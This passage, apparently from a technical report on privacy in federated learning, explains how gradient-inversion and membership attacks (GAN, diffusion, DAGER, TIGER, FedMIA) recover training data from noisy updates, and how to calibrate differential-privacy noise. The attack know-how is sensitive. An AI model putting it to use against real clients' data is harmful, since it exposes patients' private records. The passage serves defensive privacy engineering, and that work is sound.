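GGL's score doesn't show that it recovered much from the gradient, because any realistic face resembles another to some extent. Its PSNR was also nearly the same whether the defence was noise, clipping or the removal of 90% of the gradient entries. Li and colleagues report that it matched features such as hair colour, head position and background colour but didn't reproduce the exact face. It also matched gender, but gender was the label the model was learning to predict. Running the attack on pure noise would show how often the GAN produces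 such matches without any information from the client.

A generative model can also mislead an attacker about unusual images. Under a different defence, Li and colleagues tried to reconstruct a photograph of a person with a Bernese mountain dog. The reconstruction left out the person, probably because the GAN's training data had few photographs of such dogs with people. Reconstruction attacks of this kind may therefore work best on typical records. Aerni and colleagues found that membership attacks worked best on unusual ones, so a test needs both kinds of record.

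### Diffusion models and denoisers

Newer attacks use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this process to reconstruct photographs. At every step, the attack estimates the finished image, computes the gradient that image would have produced, and adjusts the next step to match the client's gradient more closely. The diffusion model also steers the result towards something that looks like a photograph.

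Meng and colleagues attacked single photographs of faces at 256 × 256 pixels. The diffusion model was trained on a different collection of faces. The attack scored 41.1 decibels without noise, 28.0 with noise of 0.01 per coordinate, 24.1 with 0.032, 15.0 with 0.1 and 9.0 with 0.32. They then compared eight attacks at noise of 0.1.

| What the attack knows about images | PSNR without noise | PSNR with noise of 0.1 |
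|---|---|---|
| Nothing (DLG) | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| Neighbouring pixels are usually similar (Geiping and colleagues) | 17.1 | 11.3 |
| Statistics stored in the attacked model | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| A GAN (three attacks, including GGL) | 13.4 to 20.1 | 12.1 to 13.9 |
| A diffusion model that the attacker fine-tunes | 29.4 | 11.7 |
| A diffusion model guided at each step (Meng and colleagues) | 41.1 | 15.0 |

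With a cut-off of 14 decibels, seven of the eight attacks would have failed. An attack's performance without noise was again a poor guide to its performance with noise. The fine-tuned diffusion model came second on clean gradients but fell behind all three GAN attacks on noisy ones.

The winning score is somewhat generous. The reconstruction improved and then got worse as it began to fit the noise, and Meng and colleagues used the original image to pick the best intermediate one to score, which a real attacker can't do. That choice might account for the lead over the best GAN attack, which was only 1.1 decibels. But an attacker who knows the noise level can instead stop the search once the remaining mismatch is about as large as the expected noise.

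An attacker can also improve an existing attack without redesigning it. *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) starts with public images similar to the client's. It computes the updates those images would produce, runs the attack on them, and trains a diffusion model to turn the blurred results back into the originals. The model thereby learns the errors that attack makes. Used with two existing attacks, it raised DreamSim, a measure of similarity designed to match human judgement, by up to 46%.

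A team running a sweep therefore can't safely count a blurred reconstruction as a failed attack. A hospital's X-rays may look unreadable straight after the attack but become identifiable once a denoiser trained on public X-rays cleans them up.

### Using the structure of the gradient

An attacker can use knowledge of how a network produces gradients, as well as the knowledge of the data that a generative model supplies. If a batch has 32 records, the gradients of hundreds of units in a fully connected layer are all weighted sums of the same 32 inputs. The attacker can estimate the space those sums span and search for the records only within it, which excludes much of the noise.

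In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) added this constraint to Geiping and colleagues' attack. They clipped each record's gradient to C = 1 and added Gaussian noise, so their results can be stated in terms of the noise multiplier σ. On a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the constrained attack generally reconstructed images more closely than the original at the same noise. Some images were still recognisable at σ = 0.0046, but every attack did badly at σ = 0.0082.

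They also attacked VGG-16, a much larger image classifier. Some images stayed recognisable at σ = 0.0026, where the noise was 5.6 times as long as the clipped gradient. At about σ = 0.0046, apparently none did, although the same noise multiplier had left recognisable images in the small network. Noise that stops an attack on one model may therefore be too little to stop it on another, even with the same C.

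None of these settings comes close to giving formal protection. At σ = 0.0082, the formal limit for a single release does not rule out a membership attack that identifies practically every member at any useful false-positive rate.

### Text attacks that noise seems to defeat

The dependence on the attack is especially clear for text, because some attacks on language models need almost exact gradients. One of them, DAGER, relies on the gradient in a language model's first attention layer being a mixture of the layer's inputs. It checks every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary and keeps those whose numerical representations lie within a very small distance of the space the gradient spans. A little noise puts the true tokens outside that distance, so the attack rejects them all.

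*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property without the strict yes-or-no test. Its attack starts with an arbitrary representation and gradually moves it closer to the space, using several layers at once, before choosing a token. The paper compares the attacks on Gemma 3, a language model with about four billion parameters, using sequences of 16 tokens. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in individual words on a scale from 0 to 100.

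| Noise per coordinate | DAGER, one sequence | TIGER, one sequence | TIGER, eight sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 19.4 |

A team sweeping with DAGER would have stopped at a noise level of 0.00001, the lowest in the experiment, even though TIGER recovered nearly the whole text at that level. Stopping there would have gained the team almost nothing, because in a separate test, fine-tuning accuracy hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, a thousand times as much.

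DAGER's score also dropped to zero when Kalikman and colleagues stored the gradients with 16-bit precision and added no noise, while TIGER's fell by less than five points. Rounding errors alone were enough to make DAGER fail, so its failure under Gaussian noise is weak evidence of privacy. The comparison isn't entirely fair to DAGER, because Kalikman and colleagues kept the first layer's tolerance at its original value. An attacker who widened it to suit the noise might have recovered something.

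TIGER's lowest scores also need to be compared with a baseline. An older attack on a different kind of language model scored about 23 on batches of 16 sequences, both with and without noise. Common words can probably produce scores of around 20 by chance, so TIGER's score of 19.4 for eight sequences may not indicate a leak.

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, reported in November 2026, that recovers private sentences from the combined updates of several clients. The attacker is a participating client who subtracts their own contribution from the combined update and searches for sentences that explain the rest. After confirming each sentence, the attacker subtracts its gradient too, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find. The attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences word for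 word.

They tested noise in only one configuration, with the small language model Pythia-160M and 128 film-review sentences from four clients. The attack recovered 100 sentences exactly without noise and none at any of the nonzero noise levels they tried. Clipping made no difference because the attack fits a separate scale for each sentence, so shrinking the gradients doesn't interfere with the match.

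The attack's zero scores under noise resemble DAGER's. The attack first lists the tokens in the clients' text by looking for nonzero rows in the part of the gradient that has one row per token. After a client or server adds Gaussian noise, every row is nonzero, so the list contains the whole vocabulary.

An adaptive attacker could look for unusually long rows instead. In Pythia-160M each row has 768 numbers. If the noise has standard deviation s per number, a row of pure noise has length about 28s, and that length varies by only about 0.7s from row to row. A token whose true gradient has length 20s would raise it to about

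√(28² + 20²) · s ≈ 34s,

which would stand out clearly even among 50,000 tokens. This would reveal only which words the clients used, and the attacker would still have to rebuild the sentences with noisier versions of the later steps. Shrikanth and colleagues counted only exact recoveries in the noise test, so their zeros don't rule out partial leaks of this kind.

### Stronger attacks for the four hospitals

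Adding another attack to a test can raise the smallest sufficient noise but can never lower it, because the noise has to stop every attack. The four hospitals planning a chest X-ray classifier should therefore choose attacks that perform well on noisy updates and tune them again at each noise level. They could train a generative model and a denoiser on the public X-ray collection that their specification lets the attacker use. To infer membership, they could combine several scores, as Bertoli did. They should not count an attack as evidence if it fails when they merely round the updates to 16 bits.

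The success criterion is also less reliable for stronger reconstruction attacks that use a generative model. If the five reviewers guessed independently, three of them would rarely pick the right X-ray out of 20. But a generative model always produces a realistic X-ray, even from pure noise. All five reviewers might then choose whichever of the 20 looks most like it, and they would all be right by chance one time in 20.

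If so, about 5% of reconstructions would succeed at any noise level, and the hospitals could never meet their requirement of no successes. They need to run each attack on pure noise first, then compare its success rate there with its success rate on real updates.

### The limit on every attack

The rate on pure noise also limits how well a better attack could do. The limit on reconstruction from a single noisy release, Φ(1/σ + Φ⁻¹(κ)), depends only on σ and on κ, the highest success rate an attacker can reach without the update. No attack can exceed this limit, whatever its generative model, search method or computing power. In the example with 1,000 pixels, knowledge of real images let the attacker ignore the noise in 980 directions. Even an attacker who had narrowed the possibilities to two records would face the noise in the one direction that separates them.

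Better knowledge of the data can still raise an attacker's total success by raising κ, the success rate of a blind guess. At σ = 1, the limit on total success is 1.8% if κ is 0.1%, and 26% if κ is 5%. At the noise levels Bouros and Liavas tested, the limit is practically 100% for both values of κ, so a better attack could succeed almost any amount more often. At σ = 5 and κ = 5%, the limit is 7.4%, so even the best possible attack on that one update would add at most 2.4 percentage points to what the attacker could achieve without it.

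## Leaks the sweep does not count: repeated rounds and tuning on private data

The limit on all attacks given at the end of the last section applies to a single noisy update, and ModelCloak's sweep attacked only the first round. Clients usually train on the same data for many rounds, so the server collects many noisy updates based on it. A team that runs a sweep on private data also trains dozens of extra models on that data. The measured attack success rate doesn't account for what an attacker can learn from the additional rounds and models.

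### How exposure grows with the number of rounds

Suppose a client takes part in k rounds and adds fresh noise with standard deviation σC each time. In every round, a membership attacker takes the same measurement as for a single release, and at the end they add up the k measurements. If the update has the full length C each time, the signals add up to kC. The noise terms are independent and partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only √k·σC. The ratio of signal to noise is

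kC / (√k·σC) = √k/σ,

the same as for a single round with noise multiplier σ/√k. Dong and colleagues proved that no attack on the k rounds can do better than this, even though each round's model depends on the noisy updates before it. For σ = 5, the limits are:

| Rounds the client takes part in | Equivalent σ for one round | Highest TPR at 1% FPR: update or no update | Highest TPR at 1% FPR: one dataset or another |
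|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 4.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 37% | 95% |

The last column applies to a server that knows the client took part and wants to know which of two datasets it used, since two clipped updates can lie 2C apart. The four hospitals face such a server because they all take part in every round and add their noise locally. At σ = 5, a test of the first round could find nothing even though the limit for identifying a patient over 100 rounds was 95%.

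These are limits, not observed rates. They assume that in every round the target's update has the full length C and the direction the attacker expects, although real gradients usually shrink. *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024), a study of location data, found that reconstruction attacks on a single round tended to succeed less often as training went on. This supports Wei and colleagues' choice of the first round as the most dangerous, but it doesn't show how much ten rounds reveal together.

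Combining rounds also helps the server reconstruct records. For the record (1, 0.5), the division attack missed the 15-decibel cut-off at σ = 0.2 and met it at σ = 0.1. If the client's gradient stayed the same for four rounds, the server could average the four messages and halve the noise from σ = 0.2 to σ = 0.1. Real gradients change as the model changes, but the server knows the model in every round and can search for one record that fits all the messages.

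### Attacks that use many rounds

*FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a membership attack for a server that keeps every client's updates. In each round, the server computes the cosine similarity between each client's update and the gradient of the candidate record. It fits a normal curve to the other clients' similarities to estimate what to expect from a client that doesn't hold the record. It then finds where the target client falls on that curve and averages this position over all rounds.

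The test used ten clients that trained together for 300 rounds without noise. On CIFAR-100 with AlexNet, an older image classifier, a basic cosine attack identified 7.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Averaging the cosine over the rounds raised this to 54.7%, and adding the comparison with other clients raised it to 67.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining rounds.

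The attack's success rose for most of training, then fell by about five percentage points. The drop reflects the attack's equal weighting of all rounds. Taking part in more rounds doesn't make a client safer, because an attacker can always ignore the later ones.

Attacks that use many rounds can also succeed against clients that add noise. In *United We Defend*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran seven such attacks against ten clients training on CIFAR-100 for 100 rounds. When two clients used DP-SGD, six of the attacks fell to AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54, close to guessing. The seventh, SeqMIA, still reached 0.81, compared with 0.89 when no client had a defence. A team that ran only the other six would probably have accepted the noise.

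Some of SeqMIA's score may have another cause. Bai and colleagues point out that when only some clients defend themselves, an attacker can more easily tell the undefended clients' records from the defended clients' own. The attacker can then rule out a record as a defended client's because another client leaked it, and the defended client's noise could not prevent that leak.

### Who knows which clients took part

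For their chosen MNIST setting, σ = 5, Wei and colleagues report ε = 0.835 at δ = 10⁻⁵ after 100 rounds. They can report such a small value because the server samples only 10% of the clients in each round. Someone who doesn't know which clients it sampled has to allow for a 90% chance that the target contributed nothing. For a guarantee with δ = 0, random sampling at rate q reduces a round's ε to

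ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)),

so ε = 1 becomes 0.16 at q = 10%. The standard accounting for DP-SGD, which Kulynych and colleagues describe, makes the same kind of assumption. Every record enters each step at random with the same probability, and the attacker doesn't learn which records entered.

ModelCloak's attacker is the server, which receives a separate message from each client and knows who sent it. The reported ε therefore doesn't apply to the attacker in the experiment. On average, a client takes part in ten of the 100 rounds. For a server that knows which ten, the signal-to-noise ratio is μ = √10/5 = 0.632. The exact relation between ε and δ for Gaussian noise is

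δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

At ε = 2.6, the two terms are about 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, so their difference, δ, is about 10⁻⁵. The correct ε for ten participations is therefore about 2.6, and the client's data can change a probability by a factor e^ε of about 13 instead of 2.3.

The ε of 2.6 applies only to distinguishing the client's updates from pure noise. If the server tries to tell which of two datasets the client used, μ doubles and ε rises to about 5.8. Some clients will also, by chance, take part in more rounds than others. In a federation of 1,000, about two clients would take part in 20 or more rounds, and for 20 rounds the limit on TPR in the comparison with pure noise is 7.6% instead of 4.5%.

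If 100 clients each add noise of σC under secure aggregation, the noise on the sum is 10σC. This raises the effective noise multiplier from 5 to 50 and lowers the limit after ten rounds to 1.2%. With distributed noise, each client would add only a tenth as much, which would improve accuracy but return the limit to 4.5%.

Secure aggregation doesn't hide from the server which clients took part, because the server selects them. The team can count sampling as protection against the server only if clients decide at random whether to take part and keep that decision from the server. It can count sampling as protection against someone who sees only the finished model. Zhu and colleagues say that secure aggregation blocks their attack, which needs individual updates, but they consider the overhead of secure aggregation an obstacle in practice.

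### Noise that depends on the client's own gradients

ModelCloak's dynamic variant replaces C with S, the length of the client's largest gradient, and adds noise of σS, so the noise shrinks as the gradients do. On MNIST this raised accuracy from 93.6% to 95.1%, and Wei and colleagues report the same ε of 0.835 as before.

That ε is not valid for the variant, because the proof compares two datasets under the same amount of noise, and here the amount depends on the private data. Suppose a client's ordinary records have gradients of length at most 1, and one unusual record has a gradient of length 4. At σ = 5, the noise on each coordinate has standard deviation 5 without the unusual record and 20 with it. An attacker can detect the record from the spread of the numbers in the message, without knowing the direction of any gradient. With 13,700 coordinates, they can estimate that spread to within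 about 0.6%, so detection is almost certain. In the extreme case, a client whose gradients are all zero adds no noise, and no finite ε covers the difference between that client and one with nonzero gradients.

The group also tried keeping the noise at σC and recalculating ε from the shorter gradients, which lowered ε from 0.835 to 0.737. This noise doesn't depend on the data, so any guarantee that C supported still holds. But the lower ε isn't justified, because it is based on the gradients the client happened to have instead of the longest ones it could have had.

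A team can adapt the clipping norm C safely by estimating it privately. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2021), each client reports one bit indicating whether its update was shorter than the current C. The server adds noise to the count of these bits and adjusts C until about the desired share of updates, such as half, are shorter than C. Every client in a round clips to the same known C, and the amount of noise does not depend on any one client's data.

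The count uses up some of the privacy budget. If the clients code the bit as +½ or −½, one client changes the total by at most ½, so noise with a standard deviation of 5 gives the count a noise multiplier of 10. Across releases, the values of 1/σ² add up. To keep the overall protection of σ = 5, the updates therefore need

1/σ² = 1/5² − 1/10² = 0.03,

or σ ≈ 5.8. That is 15% more noise, which is reasonable for 100 clients in a round. For four hospitals it wouldn't work, because noise of 5 would drown a count of four. They should choose C from public X-rays instead.

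### What the sweep itself leaks

ModelCloak's experiments used public benchmark images, so the sweep harmed nobody. A team that repeats it on real clients' data releases updates from all 30 settings. Suppose each client takes part in ten rounds per setting and the server sees every message. With σ from 1 to 6 and five values of C for each, the sum of 1/σ² over all the messages is

10 × 5 × (1/1² + 1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + 1/5² + 1/6²) ≈ 74.6.

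This is equivalent to a single release at σ = 1/√74.6 ≈ 0.12, where the limit for a membership attack is nearly 100%. The chosen run, at σ = 5, contributes 0.4 to the total. The five settings with σ = 1, which the team rejected for leaking too much, contribute 50. The team would leave out nearly all of the exposure by reporting ε for the chosen run alone.

Even if nobody sees the other runs, the chosen setting can reveal something about the data. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) trained a simple classifier on 40 artificial points and tuned one setting, the penalty for misclassified points. Without outliers, increasing the penalty reduced accuracy. After they added eight outliers, the best value was around 8. Anyone who saw the chosen value could therefore tell whether the outliers were in the data. Papernot and Steinke constructed the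 example to make the effect visible, and a single setting usually reveals little.

In an attack sweep, the choice of noise level also depends on how many private records the attacker reconstructed. One person's unusual scan can turn a pass into a failure, so the count needs protection too. If a team tests one record from each of 100 patients, one patient changes the count by at most 1. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 5 to the count would make zero successes almost indistinguishable from two or three, so the team couldn't apply a rule that requires exactly zero.

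### Paying less for private tuning

When each run satisfies ε-differential privacy by itself and the team publishes only the best one, the privacy loss can be much lower than the total for all the runs, provided the number of runs is random. Papernot and Steinke show that with a fixed number of runs m, the worst-case loss can be the full mε. Liu and Talwar (2019), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, proved that if the number of runs is drawn from a geometric distribution and each run tries a randomly chosen setting, the total loss is at most 3ε, however many runs take place. Because the number of runs is random, an attacker can't tell whether the published result was the best of many or the only one, which limits what they learn from its selection.

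Papernot and Steinke lowered the privacy loss to 2ε by drawing the number of runs from a logarithmic distribution instead, and extended the results to DP-SGD. Liu and Talwar had already shown that any method of this kind that is even weakly useful must have a privacy loss of roughly 2ε, so there is little room for improvement. With the logarithmic distribution, however, one run is always the most likely outcome. A search that averages about 21 runs has a 21% chance of stopping after the first. In an experiment on MNIST, Papernot and Steinke got better results for the same privacy loss with a Poisson distribution, which keeps the number of runs closer to its average.

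For small searches, ordinary composition works as well as private selection, which becomes better only in larger ones. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that the privacy loss from training k models grows in proportion to √k. Four runs therefore have about twice the privacy loss of one.

These theorems assume one privacy bound for all the candidates, so a sweep over noise levels doesn't meet their conditions. A team could use the bound for the least noisy setting, but that would be far too pessimistic. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. Its algorithm draws a random number k, then tries each setting i with probability e^(−εᵢk), so it skips the less private settings more often. It publishes the best result. The privacy loss is 2εᵢ plus a small extra amount ε′, where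 εᵢ belongs to the setting that produced the published result, even if the algorithm also ran much less private ones.

The search can take a lot of computing. Suppose a setting almost always gives an acceptable model, and the team wants the search to return something at least as good 90% of the time. By the theorem, if ε′ equals εᵢ, for a total of 3εᵢ, the team should list that setting about 60 times. Halving ε′ lowers the total to 2.5εᵢ but raises the number of listings to about 1,200. The algorithm skips some of the listed attempts at random.

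This method is also designed to find the best result, whereas a sweep checks whether each setting passes a threshold. According to *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (2026), the method becomes less accurate at this kind of check as the number of settings grows. The paper proposes a test whose accuracy doesn't depend on the number of settings, and whose privacy loss stays constant if every setting fails.

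These smaller privacy losses don't apply when the server watches the training. The theorems assume the attacker sees only the winner, but a federated server also receives the updates from the losing runs, so the privacy losses from all the runs add up in full. *DP-Hype* (2025) addresses this problem by having clients vote on the settings and adding noise to the votes under secure aggregation. Its proof assumes the attacker sees all the noisy vote totals, not just the winning setting. This can work with many clients, but four hospitals cast too few votes for the result to be reliable once the noise is added.

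Teams can also tune on less data or tune fewer hyperparameters. *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2023) tunes on a random subset of the private data and extrapolates the result to the full set, which reduces both privacy loss and computing time. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) tunes only the learning rate privately and reserves half of the privacy budget, measured by the signal-to-noise ratio μ, for that step. Since the squares of μ add up, the final run still gets √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 87% of the budget and needs only about 15% more noise than it would with the full budget.

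Methods with fewer settings to tune avoid some of the privacy loss from tuning. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) describes a method meant to need only one run, which combines automatic clipping with an automatic learning rate. Mehmood and colleagues compared methods for federated fine-tuning, counting the privacy loss from each method's search for settings. Their adaptive clipping, which has no extra privacy settings to tune, came first or second. It also saved computing time, since one complete training run took between 7 and 11 hours on five large processors and the other methods needed 5 to 15 times as long to tune.

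### Tuning on public data

A hyperparameter search on public data adds no privacy loss. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) counts zero loss for a public search, but for a private one it counts the full loss from every candidate and from the final selection. Its method tunes a small model and applies the settings to a larger one.

Attack results often don't carry over well from one dataset to another, though learning rates may. ModelCloak's chosen setting for CIFAR-10, σ = 3 with C = 2, also stopped every attack on the face photographs, but it let 28% of attacks succeed on MNIST. A team that had tuned on either set of colour images and then trained on handwritten digits would have badly underestimated how often attacks succeed.

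The success of membership attacks varies just as much. The version of Zhu and colleagues' attack that was strongest on CIFAR-100 identified 62.3% of members in a set of skin photographs when the clients trained AlexNet, but 31.8% when they trained an 18-layer residual network. On a diffusion model trained with CIFAR-100 images, it identified 3.0%. The attack also became more successful when clients trained for more passes per round or when classes were divided less evenly among them. A public simulation with evenly divided data could therefore understate the risk to hospitals that specialise in different diseases.

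Batch size also matters because averaging more records makes each one harder to reconstruct. If attacks fail on batches of 64 and a small clinic later trains on batches of four, those failures are weak evidence that the clinic's patients are protected. The public test should use the same model, training steps and clipping norm as the real system, with the smallest batches and the most uneven data any client might have. Even then, the public dataset may lack the rare cases that are most exposed.

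The four hospitals can still safely use public X-rays to choose the learning rate and C. If C is wrong for their own patients, the model will be less accurate, but the guarantee will hold because it depends on σ and the number of rounds. If they choose σ by attacking models trained on public X-rays, and that σ doesn't stop attacks on models trained on their own patients' X-rays, those patients lose privacy and the model's accuracy won't reveal the mistake.

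## Computing the noise from a limit on every attack

The four hospitals can set the same kind of limit an attack test uses, such as a maximum share of patients an attacker can identify, and compute the least noise at which no attack can exceed it. This avoids the risk of choosing σ on public X-rays. The calculation needs the noise multiplier, the number of rounds and the clipping rule, but it doesn't require patient data or running an attack. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) argues for general guarantees of this kind because defending against each attack separately would be "endless and ad hoc".

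### The trade-off curve

A membership attacker can always make fewer false accusations by missing more members. The trade-off curve f gives the best exchange available. For each false-positive rate α, f(α) is the lowest false-negative rate, or share of members missed, that any attack can reach. The highest possible TPR is therefore 1 − f(α). If the output reveals nothing, f(α) = 1 − α, and the attacker names members and non-members equally often. For Gaussian noise over k rounds,

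f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − √k/σ),

which is the limit from the earlier sections, restated in terms of missed members.

An (ε, δ) pair bounds this curve with straight lines. At low false-positive rates, the bound is TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. For a single release at σ = 1, the usual pair is ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Its line touches the curve at an FPR of about one in two million but is far above it at an FPR of 1%, which is why the pair gave 80% there instead of 9.2%.

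The same noise also satisfies the pair ε = 1.83, δ = 0.03. At an FPR of 1%, that pair gives 6.2% + 3.0% = 9.2%, which is the exact limit on the true-positive rate. Nobody would publish this pair, because a δ of 0.03 also permits a system that prints a person's record in full 3% of the time. A tiny δ rules out such failures, but the pair is then accurate only at false-positive rates far below the ones most people care about. The curve contains the information in every pair, so a team that uses it doesn't have to choose one.

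### Searching for the least sufficient σ

Kulynych and colleagues turned this into a procedure in their 2024 paper on attack-aware calibration. It works for DP-SGD, where the curve has no simple formula:

1. Set a target, such as a TPR of at most 5% at an FPR of 1%.
2. Pick a trial σ. For one training step, take the two output distributions, one with the target record and one without, that are easiest to tell apart.
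3. Divide the possible outputs into a fine grid. For each one, compute the logarithm of how much likelier it is with the record than without it. These values add up over the steps, so a computer can combine thousands of steps quickly.
4. Find the threshold that a total exceeds 1% of the time without the record, then compute how often a total exceeds it with the record. This is the highest possible TPR.
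5. Raise σ if the TPR is above the target and lower it if it is below, halving the search range each time.

Step 4 relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem that no test beats a threshold on this total. The grid in step 3 overstates the leak, if anything, so the result is still a valid limit. One curve takes about half a second to compute on an ordinary desktop computer, and the whole search takes about a minute for 10,000 steps. An older method, which rebuilt the curve from many (ε, δ) pairs, took one to six minutes per curve.

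The usual method converts the same target to an ε at a fixed, small δ, then finds the σ for that ε. In simulations of 10,000 training steps, Kulynych and colleagues found that skipping this conversion reduced the noise needed by up to half.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to label sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. They trained models at five noise levels, with σ between 0.57 and 0.75, and computed each model's highest possible TPR both directly and through ε. At the same stated risk, the direct calculation allowed a model that was 18.3 percentage points more accurate. Each model's noise gave people the same protection under either calculation, but converting through ε overstated the risk and so ruled out the more accurate models. They trained each model only once and tested it on 872 sentences, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

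The search also works beyond DP-SGD. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) applies it to synthetic data generators, and *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) uses trade-off curves for federations without a central server. Dong and colleagues derived a Gaussian approximation that simplifies the calculation for long training runs with random sampling, but Kulynych and colleagues warn that it overstates privacy, so noise chosen with it can be too low to meet the target.

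### A worked choice of σ

The GPT-2 calculation counts random sampling as protection, which a team can't do against a server that knows which clients took part. Without sampling, the Gaussian formula is exact and the team can solve it by hand. For a TPR of at most 5% at an FPR of 1%,

√k/σ ≤ Φ⁻¹(0.05) − Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −1.645 + 2.326 = 0.681,

so σ must be at least √k/0.681, or about 1.47√k.

To calculate σ from ε instead, the team would solve e^ε × 1% + 10⁻⁵ = 5%, which gives ε = 1.61, and then find the σ that provides this ε over all k rounds.

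| Rounds the client takes part in | Least σ, from the curve | Least σ, through ε | Least σ from the curve, if the server compares two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 14.7 | 24.2 | 29.3 |

Noise calculated from ε is 65% larger for the same guarantee. In the last column, the client's two possible updates can be 2C apart, which doubles the noise.

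These figures can be used to check ModelCloak's sweep. If its clients did clip their updates to C, a client that took part in ten rounds would have a limit of 4.5% at the setting chosen for MNIST (σ = 5), just inside the target. The limit would be 10% at the CIFAR-10 setting (σ = 3) and 23% at the setting for faces (σ = 2). The reconstruction attack failed at all three settings, so the sweep did not reveal this difference. The server also has to stop selecting a client once it has taken part in the k rounds assumed in the calculation.

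At first, the calculation gives the four hospitals too much noise to train a useful model. They take part in all 100 rounds and clip their whole updates, so hiding one patient requires σ = 29.3. After the server averages the four updates, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 14.7C, while the entire averaged update has a length of at most C.

The hospitals can do much better by clipping each patient's contribution. Suppose each hospital has 5,000 patients and takes one training step per round. It computes one gradient per patient from all of that patient's X-rays, clips it to C, adds up the 5,000 results and adds noise to the sum. Adding or removing a patient now changes the sum by at most C, so σ = 14.7 is enough. Dividing by 5,000 leaves noise of 0.003C on each weight of the hospital's average gradient. If the hospitals train just the last layer of a pretrained network, with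 10,000 weights, the noise on the average of all four hospitals' gradients has a total length of about 0.15C. Training may well work with that much noise, and the limit on membership attacks stays the same.

### Why average advantage is a poor target

The choice of which risk measure to limit matters as much as how the noise is calculated. Many researchers summarise membership risk as the attacker's advantage, which is the largest value of TPR minus FPR. Kulynych and colleagues found that calibrating directly to a chosen advantage cut the noise by up to 3.5 times compared with calibrating through ε, but they advise against using advantage as the target.

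A system might publish a person's record half the time and otherwise publish nothing. An attacker who answers "member" only on seeing the record has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 0%. The advantage (TPR minus FPR) is 50 points, the same as for an attack with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25%. But the first attack identifies half of the members with certainty, while the second wrongly labels a quarter of non-members as members.

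Kulynych and colleagues calculated how much protection a team can lose by ignoring this difference. If the team converts a 50-point cap on the advantage into ε, it gets ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, which limits the TPR to about 30% at an FPR of 10%. If it calibrates the noise to the advantage directly, the worst mechanism that meets the cap allows a TPR of 60% at the same FPR. At an FPR of 1%, the two figures are 3% and 51%.

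They built that mechanism to show the worst case, and Gaussian noise is less extreme. A single Gaussian release with an advantage of 50 points needs σ = 0.74 and allows a TPR of 16% at an FPR of 1%, still more than three times the hospitals' ceiling. The calculation does prove a limit on advantage, but advantage is a poor measure of how many people an attacker can identify with confidence. Kulynych and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the TPR at a low FPR, as in the worked example. They leave open which rates to choose and whether a conventional 5% FPR would satisfy data-protection law.

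### From membership to reconstruction

A team may not mind if an attacker learns who took part. For instance, everyone may know which hospital treated a patient, but the X-ray is private. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes defined a guarantee for this case in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022). The attacker knows every record but one and has some idea of what the missing record might be. A reconstruction succeeds if its error is below a chosen cut-off, and κ is again the highest chance that a blind guess would succeed.

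Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy*, showed how to read the limit on reconstruction off the trade-off curve. The argument is short. An attacker can turn any reconstruction method into a membership test by answering "member" when the result matches a given record. If the client used the record, the test is right as often as the reconstruction succeeds. If the client sent only noise, the result has nothing to do with the record and matches it with a probability of at most κ. The success rate of the reconstruction is thus the TPR of a test with an FPR of at most κ, and no such test can beat the curve:

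success rate ≤ 1 − f(κ) = Φ(√k/σ + Φ⁻¹(κ)).

Because of the curve's shape, this also holds on average over all the records the attacker considers possible. The relevant distance is C, even for a hospital that takes part in every round, because the comparison is with a message that contains no update.

The limits for ten rounds are:

| Chance of a correct blind guess, κ | σ = 5 | σ = 2 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
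| One in a million | 0.002% | 0.08% | 5.6% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.10% | 1.6% | 29% |
| One in 20 | 16% | 47% | 94% |

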